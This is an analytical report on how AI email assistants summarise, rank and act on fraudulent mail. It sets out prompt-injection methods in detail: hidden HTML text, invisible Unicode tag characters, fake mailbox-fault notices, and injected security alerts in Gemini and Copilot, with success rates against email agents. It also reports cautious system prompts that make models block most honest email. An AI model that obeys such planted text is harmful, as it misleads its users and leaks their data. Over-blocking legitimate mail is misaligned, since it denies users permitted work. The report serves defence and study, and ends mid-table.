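*Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (2019) reports an online experiment with 701 people that compared warnings in a banner at the top of an email with warnings placed at the suspicious link. Some link warnings appeared when the reader hovered over the link, and some disabled the link so that the reader had to click the address inside the warning. People clicked less often when the warning was at the link than when it was in a banner, and warnings that forced people to pay attention worked best.

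These designs protect someone who has opened the email and is about to click. Ruth could read the summary, open her bank's website and pay without reaching the link. For her, the equivalent of a warning at the link would be a warning in the summary, right beside the request to pay.

Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, tested whether a model could write the explanations in phishing warnings. The 750 participants, who believed they were trying out a new email program, went through an inbox of 14 emails, two of them phishing. A warning appeared if they clicked a phishing link, and also for one legitimate email, as a deliberate false alarm. Four groups saw explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B, which either named a suspicious feature or described what would have made the email safe. A fifth group saw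 warnings written by experts.

People ignored between 7.5% and 14.6% of the warnings about real phishing, depending on the group. The rate was lowest for Claude's explanations of suspicious features and highest for Llama's, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 150 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, so the similar results for Claude and the experts are weaker evidence that a model can replace the experts than Cau and colleagues suggest. The expert group came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between it and the other groups. They had also checked the models' texts for invented details, a check that would not be guaranteed with a live assistant.

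People ignored the false alarm only about 10% to 14% of the time, hardly more often than they ignored warnings about real phishing. They mostly did what the warning advised, whether or not it was right. They had nothing to lose by turning back, because the inbox was invented, so real employees might ignore such warnings more often when they need what is behind the link. Still, the result suggests that we can't rely on readers to correct an assistant's mistakes. Participants also found Llama's warnings easier to understand than the experts', but didn't click less.

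### When a summary could expose the fraud

There is also a good case that summaries make fraud easier to spot, contrary to the laundering hypothesis. A long, polished email can hide a simple demand, and a summary of who is asking for what may make the demand look strange. Kashapov, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) built an early system on this idea in *Email Summarization to Assist Users in Phishing Identification*. It cut an email to about a fifth of its length and listed the psychological pressures in it, such as authority and scarcity, and the actions the sender wanted. They did not test it on users.

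Their own example shows how a summary can leave out signs of fraud. In a fake virus alert, the sender asks the recipient to click for an "upgrade" and claims in capitals that changing the password could spread the virus. The summary kept the request to click and a sentence of confidentiality boilerplate but dropped the absurd claim about the password, so it would have been little help on its own. The system warned that the email was very likely to be phishing based on what its other parts found when they looked for pressure and suspicious requests.

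Better evidence comes from a test of PiMRef, a detector that compares the sender's address with the official domains of whoever the sender claims to be. In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026) showed ten emails to 20 volunteers with computing backgrounds. Half of the volunteers also saw the tool's explanations, which highlighted the claimed identity and the requested action. Accuracy was 92% with explanations and 69% without, and the average time per email was 37 seconds with explanations and 50 without.

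The gain is large, but the study was very small. All five phishing emails were fake invitations from conferences or journals. "Unsure" counted as a wrong answer, so some of the improvement could reflect greater confidence rather than better judgment. Liu and colleagues don't mention planting errors like those that misled Bono's analysts. The volunteers also had the full email in front of them, so the result supports adding a checked explanation to an email, but not replacing the email with a summary.

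The benefit may vary by type of scam. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), AI assistance raised people's accuracy by about 6 percentage points across eight messaging scenarios. The gain was 23 points or more for a job scam, but there was almost no gain for scams that involved authority or investment.

Winokur and colleagues' participants missed a quarter of the phishing even though they could read the whole email. In everyday life, people are often doing something else while they read. Binghamton University describes experiments in which 977 people tried to spot phishing while memorising numbers or details of their work, and their accuracy fell sharply when they had a lot to remember.

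A summary should therefore be compared with a hurried glance at the email, and the outcome probably depends on what the assistant adds. "Pay the £18,400 invoice to the new account by Friday" gives Ruth nothing to question. If the summary also said that the request came from an address Northgate had never used and that the account was in another company's name, she could confirm both points in seconds. Earlier research suggests that this ease of checking matters. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. An inbox that shows the summary first does the reverse, so it is even more important that the summary includes something Ruth can check.

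## Can a sender dictate what the summary says?

A sender can sometimes dictate what the summary says. Researchers have made Gemini and Copilot display warnings that the sender of an email had written, and an attack on dozens of less well-known email agents eventually worked on all of them. In 2026 fraudsters began trying the same thing in real emails, but it is unclear whether or how often they succeed.

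Ruth's fraudster got a summary that helped the fraud just by writing a plausible email. Prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a message as an instruction, gives a sender more control. It can add claims to the summary that Ruth wouldn't see in the email itself, and leave out details from the email. It can also make a claim seem to come from Google or Microsoft instead of a timber supplier.

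### Two versions of one email

A sender can hide text in an email's HTML by colouring it white or setting its font size to zero. The model may still receive this text even though the reader can't see it.

The security company Forcepoint tested this in August 2026 with an email about an invoice. The summariser received 1,009 characters, according to ReversingLabs, but the mail program displayed only 537. The other 472 contained instructions to summarise a hidden set of facts instead of the visible ones and not to mention the switch. The only trace on the screen was some extra white space above the sign-off. The summary gave the wrong dates and an invoice amount more than five times the real one, with no hint that anything was wrong.

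Forcepoint fixed its criteria for success in advance, which makes the result more credible. However, it deliberately used a summariser with no defences, so the test shows what can happen without any. Google and Microsoft do put defences around their summarisers, so Ben Gibney, a researcher at Forcepoint, went too far in saying the test proved that the attack works reliably in production conditions.

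A sender can also hide text by writing it in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes an invisible copy of the ordinary alphabet, digits and punctuation. These "tag" characters were originally for marking the language of a text and are now largely obsolete, apart from a few uses such as the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales (Microsoft, 2026). Most programs don't display tag characters, but a language model that receives the raw text may be able to decode them. Security researchers call this technique ASCII smuggling.

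Some attacks need no hidden text. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, described one that used a fabricated email thread. Attackers also have less need to hide text if the reader never opens the email, because the reader won't see a sentence at the bottom of a long message anyway.

Suppose the fraudster had sent Ruth a dull note about oak prices, with a hidden paragraph about Northgate's new bank account. Her summary might have been the same as before. Opening the email would have helped her in a different way, but only if she compared it with the summary. The visible note would have contained no deadline, no account in a stranger's name and no request for payment at all, and that mismatch would have been a very good reason to ring Tom.

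### Gemini's false security alert

The best-known demonstration involved Gemini in Gmail. Figueroa (2025) disclosed a flaw in *Phishing For Gemini* on 10 July 2025, after another researcher had reported it to 0DIN, the Mozilla Foundation's programme that rewards people for finding security flaws in AI products. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) gives the researcher's name as blurrylogic.

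The email contained an invisible instruction, worded as if it came from an administrator. When the recipient opened the email and asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, along with a phone number. Anyone who called would have reached the attacker. The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to flag.

Figueroa suggests that the administrator's tone gave the instruction extra weight, and that existing safeguards mostly checked visible text. Both explanations are plausible, but he tests neither and gives no success rate. 0DIN rated the social impact as moderate. An attacker could send such emails in bulk, but each victim would still have to use the summary and act on it. TechSpot pointed out that the Gmail mobile app produced summaries automatically, which removes the first of those steps.

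Google said it had seen no sign of anyone manipulating Gemini in this way, SC Media reported, and that it was constantly training its models to resist such attacks. Google handles the mail, so it is better placed than anyone to know. But it could only count the injections its own tools recognised, and it had an obvious interest in reassuring customers.

According to Android Authority, Google also pointed to its growing collection of malicious prompts and to Gemini's requests for confirmation before certain actions, such as deleting a task. In June 2025, a month before the demonstration, Google (2025) had described how Gemini checks web addresses and replaces unsafe ones in a Gmail summary with the words "suspicious link removed". This helps against many phishing emails but would not have removed the phone number in the false alert. Figueroa recommended checking finished summaries for phone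 numbers and urgent security language as well as web addresses.

Hidden instructions were still a problem in October 2025, when security researchers found that Gemini was vulnerable to instructions in invisible Unicode characters and Google declined to fix the flaw, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025). An AI wrote that entry, so it is weak evidence about the details.

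### One email, three Copilots

Microsoft's Copilot had a similar flaw, but whether the attack worked depended on where the reader asked for the summary. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, compares the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the email, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

The testers first added a blunt instruction to an email with little else in it. Copilot detected the instruction and gave no summary. They then put the instruction at the end of a longer and more natural business email, and the three began to differ:

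| Where the reader asks | What Copilot did with the longer email |
|---|---|
| Summarize button in Outlook | Often gave a normal summary, but sometimes included fragments of the attacker's text |
| Copilot pane in Outlook | Usually ignored the instruction or refused, but complied in some email programs |
| Copilot in Teams | Gave a normal summary, then added the attacker's text |

In a more realistic version, the added text was a security alert about an unrecognised sign-in, with a link to secure the account. The testers could also hide the instruction from the reader with the usual display tricks.

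Permiso gives no counts, so its finding that Teams was the most compliant is only an impression. It also doesn't establish why the three differed, though each may assemble its prompt differently or use different filters. A good result for one button does little to predict the result for another, and Ruth can't tell that "Copilot" is safer in one window than in another. The effect of the longer email is also worrying, because a real fraudster would write something that looks like ordinary business mail, not a bare command.

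Permiso reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days, began to release fixes in February and told Permiso on 11 March that the fixes had reached every affected product. The next day it published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 7.1 out of 10.

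Copilot may still follow such instructions after the fix. Microsoft had traced part of the problem to how some programs displayed content and handled links, so some of the changes may have made an injected link harder to use without making the model less likely to write one. Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, reported that the findings did not indicate widespread use by attackers.

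Using the assistant to steal data is different from misleading the reader, although a single email can attempt both. In one of Permiso's tests, Copilot looked up recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link, so clicking the link could have sent them to the attacker. EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw discovered in 2025, could leak data without any click. Hive Security gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and calls it the first attack of this kind on an AI system in commercial use. *SearchLeak* (Taler, June 2026) describes a flaw of the same name that required one click but no hidden text in an email. The victim followed a link to a genuine Microsoft address that carried instructions for Copilot's search tool. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put what it found into the web address of an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker.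 Microsoft has fixed this flaw. A thief could use a flaw like these to copy Northgate's real invoices and write Ruth a much more convincing email, but the flaw itself would not change her summary.

### An attack on 63 email agents

The Gemini and Copilot cases show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) reports success rates.

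Most earlier injections are instructions to the model to drop its task and do something else. Wu and colleagues instead wrote emails that imitate technical notices from the mail system, which report a fault in the mailbox and present the attacker's goal as the repair. A model that treats the notice as genuine can carry out that goal as a step towards completing the reader's request.

They first tried this on agents they had built with four common software toolkits and six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacks had four goals: to forward private mail to the attacker, to send phishing emails from the victim's account, to clutter or delete the victim's mail, and to give the reader a false answer. To test the last goal, the researchers asked the agent to read the latest email. They counted the attack as a success only if the reply matched the attacker's chosen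 text, such as a notice to pay an electricity bill through the attacker's website.

Each method had 120 trials per goal. The table compares the new attack with some of the older ones.

| How the researchers produced the attack | False answer to the reader | All four goals |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful of four standard templates | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| A language model wrote it freely | 20.8% | 14.4% |
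| A language model wrote it as a mail administrator | 29.2% | 22.5% |
| Most successful of three automated search methods | 49.2% | 33.1% |
| False report of a mailbox fault | 79.2% | 73.5% |

Misleading the reader was the easiest goal for almost every attack method. This makes sense because the agent only has to write a reply, whereas to forward mail it has to find the right message and use several tools correctly. The usual safeguard of asking a person to approve each action doesn't help, since a false answer involves no action to approve.

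The well-known template attacks mostly failed against these models, but that is only partly reassuring, because a test that uses only such attacks could make an agent look much safer than it is. Across all four goals, the new attack succeeded in 57.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% with DeepSeek-V3.2. These results don't show whether the stronger models released since then resist it better.

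Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to find out what made it work. Without the false fault, the success rate fell from 73.5% to 23.1%. With the fault but without the explanation linking it to the attacker's goal, the rate fell only to 40.4%. The attack therefore depended more on the false fault than on the explanation. The agents accepted a stranger's claim about the state of the mailbox, although they could have checked it with the mail server. Ruth's assistant made much the same mistake when it reported that Northgate had changed banks.

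The researchers then looked for real applications to test on GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share software and models. They found 104 candidates, of which 63 worked with a test mailbox. They do not name the applications because the flaws remain unfixed. Most were more than hobby projects, since 50 had both an official website or similar page and a record of published versions, and half had more than 5,000 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The test did not cover the assistants that Google and Microsoft build into Gmail and Outlook, which appear in the results only as mailboxes the applications connected to.

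Every application eventually gave in. With Gmail mailboxes, the researchers paired each of the 63 applications with each of the six models, making 378 combinations, and needed 696 attempts to succeed once with all of them. That is an average of 1.84 attempts, ranging from 1.41 with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 2.40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.2 and ten different email services, the average was 1.89. (The paper's total of 870 tests seems to count the 63 pairings of Gmail and GPT-5.2 twice.)

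These averages can be turned into a rough success rate. If every attempt has the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the average number of attempts up to the first success is 1/p. An average of 1.84 therefore implies

p = 1 / 1.84 ≈ 0.54.

In this part of the study, attempts to steal private mail succeeded in 76.7% of the trials on the researchers' own agents. The real applications were apparently harder to attack, but this would hardly discourage a fraudster who can send another email for almost nothing. If each email has a 54% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.46³, or about 90%. The true chance may be lower, because an application that resists one email is probably more likely to resist the next.

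Wu and colleagues did not measure how often the 63 applications would give a reader a false answer. The rate is probably at least as high as the rate for stealing mail, since producing a false answer was slightly easier than stealing mail in the first experiment. The researchers reported the flaws to 67 vendors. Only 22 acknowledged them, and the flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out.

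### Attacks in real mail

In all these tests, researchers attacked mailboxes they controlled. Criminals have also used hidden text, but mostly against security software rather than readers' assistants.

One early example was an email of 6 September 2025 that claimed to contain an invoice from Booking.com. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reported that the email contained hidden text instructing any language model reading it to classify the email as benign. Other phishers hide a large amount of harmless text, in one case a whole romance novel, hoping a filter will judge the email by it. A researcher told IT Brew that he had found a few dozen different examples in a week but hadn't seen the trick work.

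This pattern continued into 2026. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) analysed a campaign that used fake shared documents to steal passwords. A block of text far below the visible message imitated the data a web browser might supply to an AI assistant. Scholten and Filar, who work for the email security company Sublime Security, interpret it as an attempt to confuse AI scanners. They wrote in June that almost all the injections they had seen in real mail were attempts to get security tools to judge the message harmless.

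Criminals have good reason to target the scanners first, because an email has to get past them before it can deceive anyone. An injection aimed at a summary can only affect recipients who use an assistant.

Invisible characters alone don't prove that a sender is targeting an AI system. Microsoft was searching for hidden instructions when the number of emails with invisible "tag" characters jumped from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. It stayed high for about three months. In the emails Microsoft sampled, however, the characters contained no instructions. The senders had inserted them into words such as "funding" to hide those words from filters, as spammers have long done with other characters. Microsoft says other signs identified more than 99% of the messages as spam.

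Some companies try to influence assistants for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different such prompts in links collected from email traffic. In its example, someone clicks a "summarize" button, which opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt makes the assistant remember a particular website as a trusted source. A fraudster could use the same method to make an assistant trust a fake supplier.

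Clearer evidence of fraud aimed at readers' assistants appeared in October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. On 22 October, Sublime Security observed a campaign that closely resembles the attack on Ruth. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reported that the emails contained invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity company, and mostly went to financial controllers. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the recipient's own firm, invented earlier replies to make the request look like part of a conversation, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

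These emails also contained an instruction for AI agents that summarise or act on mail. The senders hid it in two ways, by writing it in tag characters and by placing it in a section that the mail program would not display. Sublime Security likewise describes the injection as aimed at email AI agents. The hidden instruction is good evidence that fraudsters now consider a finance worker's assistant worth attacking, but it doesn't show that any assistant obeyed.

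The total number of such attacks is hard to estimate. Most reports come from email security companies, which benefit from alarming customers but also miss any injection their tools fail to detect. Steve Wilson, who founded an AI security project at the non-profit OWASP, has less reason to exaggerate. Commenting on Forcepoint's test, he told ReversingLabs that attackers were experimenting with the technique, but that he had seen no evidence of routine, large-scale use in email.

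Hidden instructions can also lead a filter to stop an invoice that otherwise looks ordinary. Legitimate emails rarely contain tag characters, except in the occasional flag emoji, so Microsoft treats them as a strong sign of abuse. The fraudster who targeted Ruth didn't use hidden instructions, and her summary still included an instruction to pay.

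## Can a fraudulent message get itself sorted as important or safe?

Yes, and the sender doesn't need hidden instructions. A deadline, a sum of money and a sender with authority make an email look important, but they are also common in fraud, so an assistant that scores only importance will tend to promote scams. Having the model look for fraud as well helps, but the results depend heavily on the developer's instructions, and an attacker who guesses the rule they set can sometimes satisfy it for about $10.

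### Important and suspicious for the same reasons

Microsoft's advice on phishing conflicts with how Outlook's Prioritize feature ranks emails. Prioritize favours emails that require action, but Microsoft's *Protect yourself from phishing* lists an urgent call to action as the first warning sign. Prioritize also takes account of job titles, but Microsoft warns on another page of fraudsters who pose as someone in authority, such as the IT department.

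The same conflict arises in Gmail. Google gives a bill due tomorrow as an example of what should rise to the top of AI Inbox, and Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* explains that AI Inbox shows in bold what the reader has to do, such as meet a due date. A bill due tomorrow is also a good disguise for a fraudulent email. *How to spot a phishing email*, from the British government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign, warns of fake emails that seem to come from a bank or the tax office and of pressure to respond quickly.

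Much real phishing fits this description. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to classify 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. About 16% were about invoices and 13% about the recipient's accounts, and almost two thirds posed as a company. However, promotions were the largest group, at 21%, and another 12% were romance scams. A sorter would probably rank many of those low, so sorting by importance can also protect the reader from some phishing.

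The problem comes from treating an email's importance and its chance of being fraudulent as one estimate. An importance score estimates how much Ruth would lose by overlooking an email if it were genuine. Overlooking the email about Northgate's new bank account could delay a delivery of oak, so its score should be high. Ignoring the chance of fraud would put the fraudster's email at the top of the inbox, but if the assistant simply subtracts that chance from the importance score, a supplier's genuine change of bank details may rank too low for Ruth to notice.

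Both companies filter mail before they rank it. AI Inbox leaves out spam and covers only Gmail's "Primary" tab, and Outlook does not score quarantined messages. This should remove most crude phishing, but Ruth's email had already passed her provider's filter.

Outlook also shows the reader a few lines on why Copilot rated an email as important. For Ruth's email, the reason given might be that a supplier needs payment by Friday, so Copilot would be repeating the fraudster's deadline. Readers can also add their own rules, and one of Microsoft's examples covers external emails from a partner company. The fraudster's email would fit such a rule unless Copilot detected the wrong domain. Microsoft has reported rolling the feature out to 3.7 million email accounts. Apple's software has already marked some scams as priority messages.

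### 220,000 decisions about links

A developer could also have the assistant judge whether an email is safe. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) used a benchmark called PhishNChips to test how well models make this judgment. Each model acted as an email agent and had to decide, without a person's help, whether to follow the link in an email or block it.

The benchmark has 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. The phishing emails contain real malicious links from public lists, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote their text. Litvak favoured links on services that models tend to treat as safe, such as Google Docs. The legitimate emails cover routine matters like receipts, shared files and calendar invitations.

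Litvak ran 11 models with each of 10 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Each pairing of model and prompt made 2,000 decisions, for a total of 220,000. The models were fast and fairly cheap, because a company would probably use that kind to sort mail. Six of the prompts gave the model a general attitude to the job. The table shows the average results for all 11 models.

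| Attitude in the system prompt | Phishing let through | Honest emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the user and err on the side of caution | 7% | 57% |
| Process the inbox efficiently, telling safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% |
| Treat sharing between colleagues as routine | 37% | 32% |
| Be helpful and avoid being too restrictive | 40% | 36% |
| Just decide whether the user should click | 43% | 23% |
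| Spare a busy boss unnecessary delays | 55% | 26% |

None of these would be good enough for a real inbox. The last is the most worrying, because a developer of a productivity assistant might well write something like it without thinking about security.

GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, had the widest range. With the cautious prompt, it let through under 1% of the phishing emails but also blocked about 83% of the legitimate ones. With the prompt about the busy boss, it approved nearly everything, including 97% of the phishing. The wording mainly changed how readily the model blocked emails, and it didn't distinguish phishing from legitimate mail very well with either prompt.

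Litvak also compared the effects of the system prompt and the request that accompanies each email, using two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash caught 53% of the phishing when neither prompt mentioned security, 67% when only the request did, and 99% when only the system prompt did. When both mentioned it, the model caught 86%, less than with the system prompt alone. These figures measure only how much phishing was caught, so some of the gain probably came from blocking more email of every kind. Still, they suggest that if Ruth asks the assistant to watch out for phishing, this won't fully make up for a careless system prompt, which she probably can't see.

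### A rule that an attacker can satisfy

General caution caused too many false alarms, so Litvak wrote more specific prompts. One told the model to rely mainly on whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. In mass phishing they usually differ, because the fraudster sends the email from one place and hosts the fake page elsewhere. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 3.8% of legitimate ones. GPT-5.2 did slightly better overall, with 93.4% and 2.0%, when the prompt also warned it not to trust the email's content.

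An adaptive attacker can get round the rule by registering a domain, for about $10 a year, and using it for both the sender's address and the link. Ruth's fraudster already owns northgate-timber-billing.example and would only have to host the supposed letter from the bank there. In the benchmark, 73 of the 1,000 phishing emails had matching domains like this. The table shows average recall for these emails and for the rest.

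| System prompt | Recall, other phishing | Recall, matching domains |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the domains | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Compare the domains and distrust the content | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Just decide whether the user should click | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Err on the side of caution | 93.1% | 96.6% |

When phishing emails had matching domains, the two domain rules lost about half their recall, and some models lost much more. GPT-4o-mini's recall fell from 98.7% to 30.1%, but its overall recall was still 93.7% because so few of the phishing emails had matching domains.

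The rule led the models to approve emails that they would otherwise have blocked. With the plain prompt, they caught 81% of these emails, a higher share than of the other phishing. One possible reason is that these emails linked to unfamiliar domains, while much of the other phishing linked to well-known services.

Given the rule, the models reasoned correctly. A matching domain should multiply the odds of fraud by

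P(match | fraud) / P(match | honest).

In the benchmark, 98.4% of the honest emails had matching domains. If the 73 were the only phishing emails with matching domains, the factor is 0.073 / 0.984, or about 0.07. A model that starts at a 50% chance of fraud should lower it to about 7%. But if every fraudster registers a matching domain, the factor becomes 1 / 0.984, or about 1.02, and the chance stays at about 50%. A matching domain is good evidence that an email is honest only while few attackers register one, and a model can't determine from one email whether that is still the case.

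The models' explanations fit this account. Litvak searched 281 of them, all for phishing that the models had let through, and reports that 98% showed this kind of reasoning. That figure seems too high, because the search terms included phrases such as "no red flags". About 65% explicitly mentioned matching domains. In roughly a tenth, the model noted something odd, such as a strange web address, but approved the email anyway because the domains matched. The prompt had described the domains as the main thing to check, but not as the only thing.

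Litvak also argues that narrow rules make some good models worse. With the domain rule, recall fell from 94.6% to 75.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 96.9% to 90.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 94.7% to 85.0% for GPT-5.2. Litvak's explanation, that these models had been weighing several cues and now relied on one, is plausible. But "good" overstates their earlier performance. With the six general prompts, they blocked on average 81%, 70% and 52% of the honest emails, respectively. With the domain rule, Haiku blocked under 3%, so an office could at least have used it, even though it missed more phishing. The drop in recall on emails with matching domains is better evidence that a narrow rule can do harm.

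A tenth prompt let the model block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 76.7% of the matching-domain phishing and blocked 8.2% of the legitimate emails. Claude Haiku caught 95.9% but blocked 67.6% of the legitimate emails. A developer who switches models therefore has to retest the prompt.

Litvak sees a limit to what any prompt can achieve, based partly on a second test of ten emails that had got past three models with this last prompt. Most got through again, but this is weak evidence because Litvak had picked those emails for having already succeeded. A stronger reason is that the models had no information beyond the email itself. GPT-4o-mini called one attacker's domain "established" although it could not look up the domain's age. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) proposes giving the model some of the reader's past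 legitimate emails and a report on the domain's reputation.

### One flag in nine

Half of the emails in PhishNChips are phishing, but the share in a working inbox is far smaller. Suppose that 50 out of 10,000 emails are phishing, and that the assistant has GPT-4o-mini's recall of 93.7% and false positive rate of 3.8%. It will catch

50 × 0.937 ≈ 47

phishing emails and wrongly flag

9,950 × 0.038 ≈ 378

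honest ones. Only 47 of its 425 flags are right, or about one in nine. On the benchmark, where the two kinds are equally common, 96% of the same assistant's flags would be right.

The rates may also be too favourable. Honest emails often link to another domain, as when a colleague shares a Google Docs file or a newsletter links to an outside site. Litvak tested the domain rule on another 100 honest emails of this kind, and GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% while Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%. The table shows what happens to the 10,000 emails if attackers adapt, or if one honest email in five (a share assumed for illustration) links to another domain.

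| Assumption | Phishing caught, of 50 | Honest emails flagged, of 9,950 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from the benchmark | 47 | 378 | 1 in 9 |
| All phishing has matching domains | 15 | 378 | 1 in 26 |
| One honest email in five links to another domain | 47 | about 1,650 | 1 in 36 |

A flag that is right one time in nine can still be useful. It raises the chance of fraud from 0.5% to 11%, which is enough reason to ring Tom before sending £18,400, but not enough to delete the email. Ruth would also see eight false alarms for every real one, and might well start to ignore the flags. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

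The share of 50 in 10,000 is also invented, and the true figure depends on the filters that screen messages before they reach the assistant. Good filters leave less phishing for the assistant to find. The phishing that remains is probably harder to detect, so the assistant's recall may be lower as well.

The benchmark also doesn't test how models triage urgent but honest emails, because Litvak excluded urgent language and requests to verify anything from its honest emails. If a real supplier needs payment by Friday, an importance sorter should promote the email, but a fraud detector might block it. The models had no access to authentication results or past correspondence, which a mail provider could supply. The results date from March 2026 and leave out the most capable models of that time, so today's best may do considerably better.

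### Scams that only ask for a reply

Some scams have no link to check. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) studied screenshots of 175,430 scam exchanges from text messages and chat apps that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. They distinguish click-based scams, which send a link straight away, from reply-based scams, which start a conversation and ask for money or personal details later. One reply-based type is the wrong-number scam, which opens with a friendly message apparently meant for someone else.

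Reports of reply-based scams roughly doubled each year, while reports of click-based scams grew by 57% a year. More people may have started posting their screenshots, so the trend in actual scams is less certain.

Lu and colleagues gave four models the scams, along with ordinary conversations from a public collection, and asked for a one-word verdict on each. They kept the request simple to imitate someone who pastes a suspicious text into a chatbot.

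The models made very different mistakes. Mistral Fraud, a Mistral model that its developer had tuned to detect fraud, wrongly flagged 60.2% of the honest conversations. GPT-5 raised few false alarms but missed 18.8% of the scams. LLaMA 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagging 0.5% of the honest conversations. At these error rates, if 50 of 10,000 messages were scams, about half of the messages LLaMA 3.3 flagged would be scams.

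A model would probably do worse than that on a real phone. The honest conversations were chats between people, not text messages, and probably include few delivery notices or bank alerts, which are the honest messages that most resemble scams. A model would probably flag those more often than chats.

All four models missed wrong-number scams more than any other kind. Fake postal and road-toll messages were among the easiest to catch because fraudsters reuse almost the same wording. A reply-based scam changes with the victim's answers, and its first message may contain nothing suspicious. Many of the entries were whole conversations, so a sorter that has to judge the opening text alone would have even less evidence. If the sorter also answers messages, a wrong verdict could lead it to start a conversation with the scammer.

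GPT-5 also gave no verdict on 6,149 of the scams, about 3.5%, because the service rejected them for content such as profanity. If a developer sets the sorter to treat messages without a verdict as safe, a sender can avoid the check by including content that the service rejects.

The same gap exists in email. A rule that compares the sender's domain with the link's domain can't catch a phishing email that doesn't use a link. Park and colleagues found that 18.2% of phishing emails asked only for an action that didn't involve a link, such as phoning a number or replying. Among emails about invoices, 59% directed the recipient to a phone call or a messaging service. In the small group that posed as a colleague or other internal contact, 60% asked for an email reply.

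Replying to a fraudster may make their next message look more important. AI Inbox identifies important people partly by how often the reader emails them, and Microsoft describes Prioritize as learning from the reader's past behaviour. Each time Ruth writes back to ask which order the £18,400 is for, the fraudster looks a little more like one of her regular contacts. How much this would change the ranking is untested, and it may depend on whether the sorter counts replies to a stranger the same way as emails Ruth starts herself.

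## What happens when the assistant replies or acts by itself?

An agent that acts before anyone has read the message can misjudge it and send a password, click a harmful link or make a payment. In experiments from 2026, most agents recognised fraud when asked about it, but many went along with it when it came up during a task. The best models did this much less often than the cheaper ones.

### No second reader

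In the invented example from earlier, half of the bookkeepers who read the assistant's summary paid the £18,400. The rest didn't, perhaps because they were suspicious and rang the supplier. When an agent pays invoices by itself, no bookkeeper has the chance to stop the payment. If the agent accepts 60% of such emails as genuine and Ruth would have stopped half of those payments, the share of frauds that succeed doubles from 30% to 60%.

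*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives an example of an agent that controls a computer. The agent read an email in which someone named Maria Garcia asked to update her bank account number. It searched for her name in the staff spreadsheet and didn't find it. That was a good reason to suspect fraud, but the agent treated her name as a missing entry, added a row for her and typed in the account number.

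Automation also helps attackers prepare. A fraudster who writes to Ruth learns little if she doesn't answer, but anyone can pay for access to the model behind an agent and test emails on it in private. An email that works in testing may then work on every office whose agent uses the same model.

### Emails tuned against an agent

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from this kind of rehearsal. They gave six agents one email at a time, with its sender, subject, text and links. Each agent could report the email, archive it, ignore it, unsubscribe, reply, follow up, click a link or provide information, and could also draft a reply. The researchers recorded each choice but did not carry out any actions.

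They counted the first four actions as detection. Clicking, providing information or drafting an unsafe reply counted as compliance. A harmless reply, such as a question about the order number, counted as neither.

All six agents detected every phishing email from older public collections, some of which date from 2005 to 2008, and complied with none. These emails may have been in the models' training data, and phishing has changed since then.

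The researchers then had a language model write new phishing emails from a set of instructions. After each batch, a second model reviewed how the agent had done and proposed one change to the instructions, which the researchers kept only if the next emails did better. They ran 25 rounds per agent. The emails had to be realistic and could not include fake system messages or commands to the agent, so they relied on social engineering alone. The table compares emails from the original instructions with those from the best round.

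| Agent | Detection, before | Detection, after | Compliance, before | Compliance, after |
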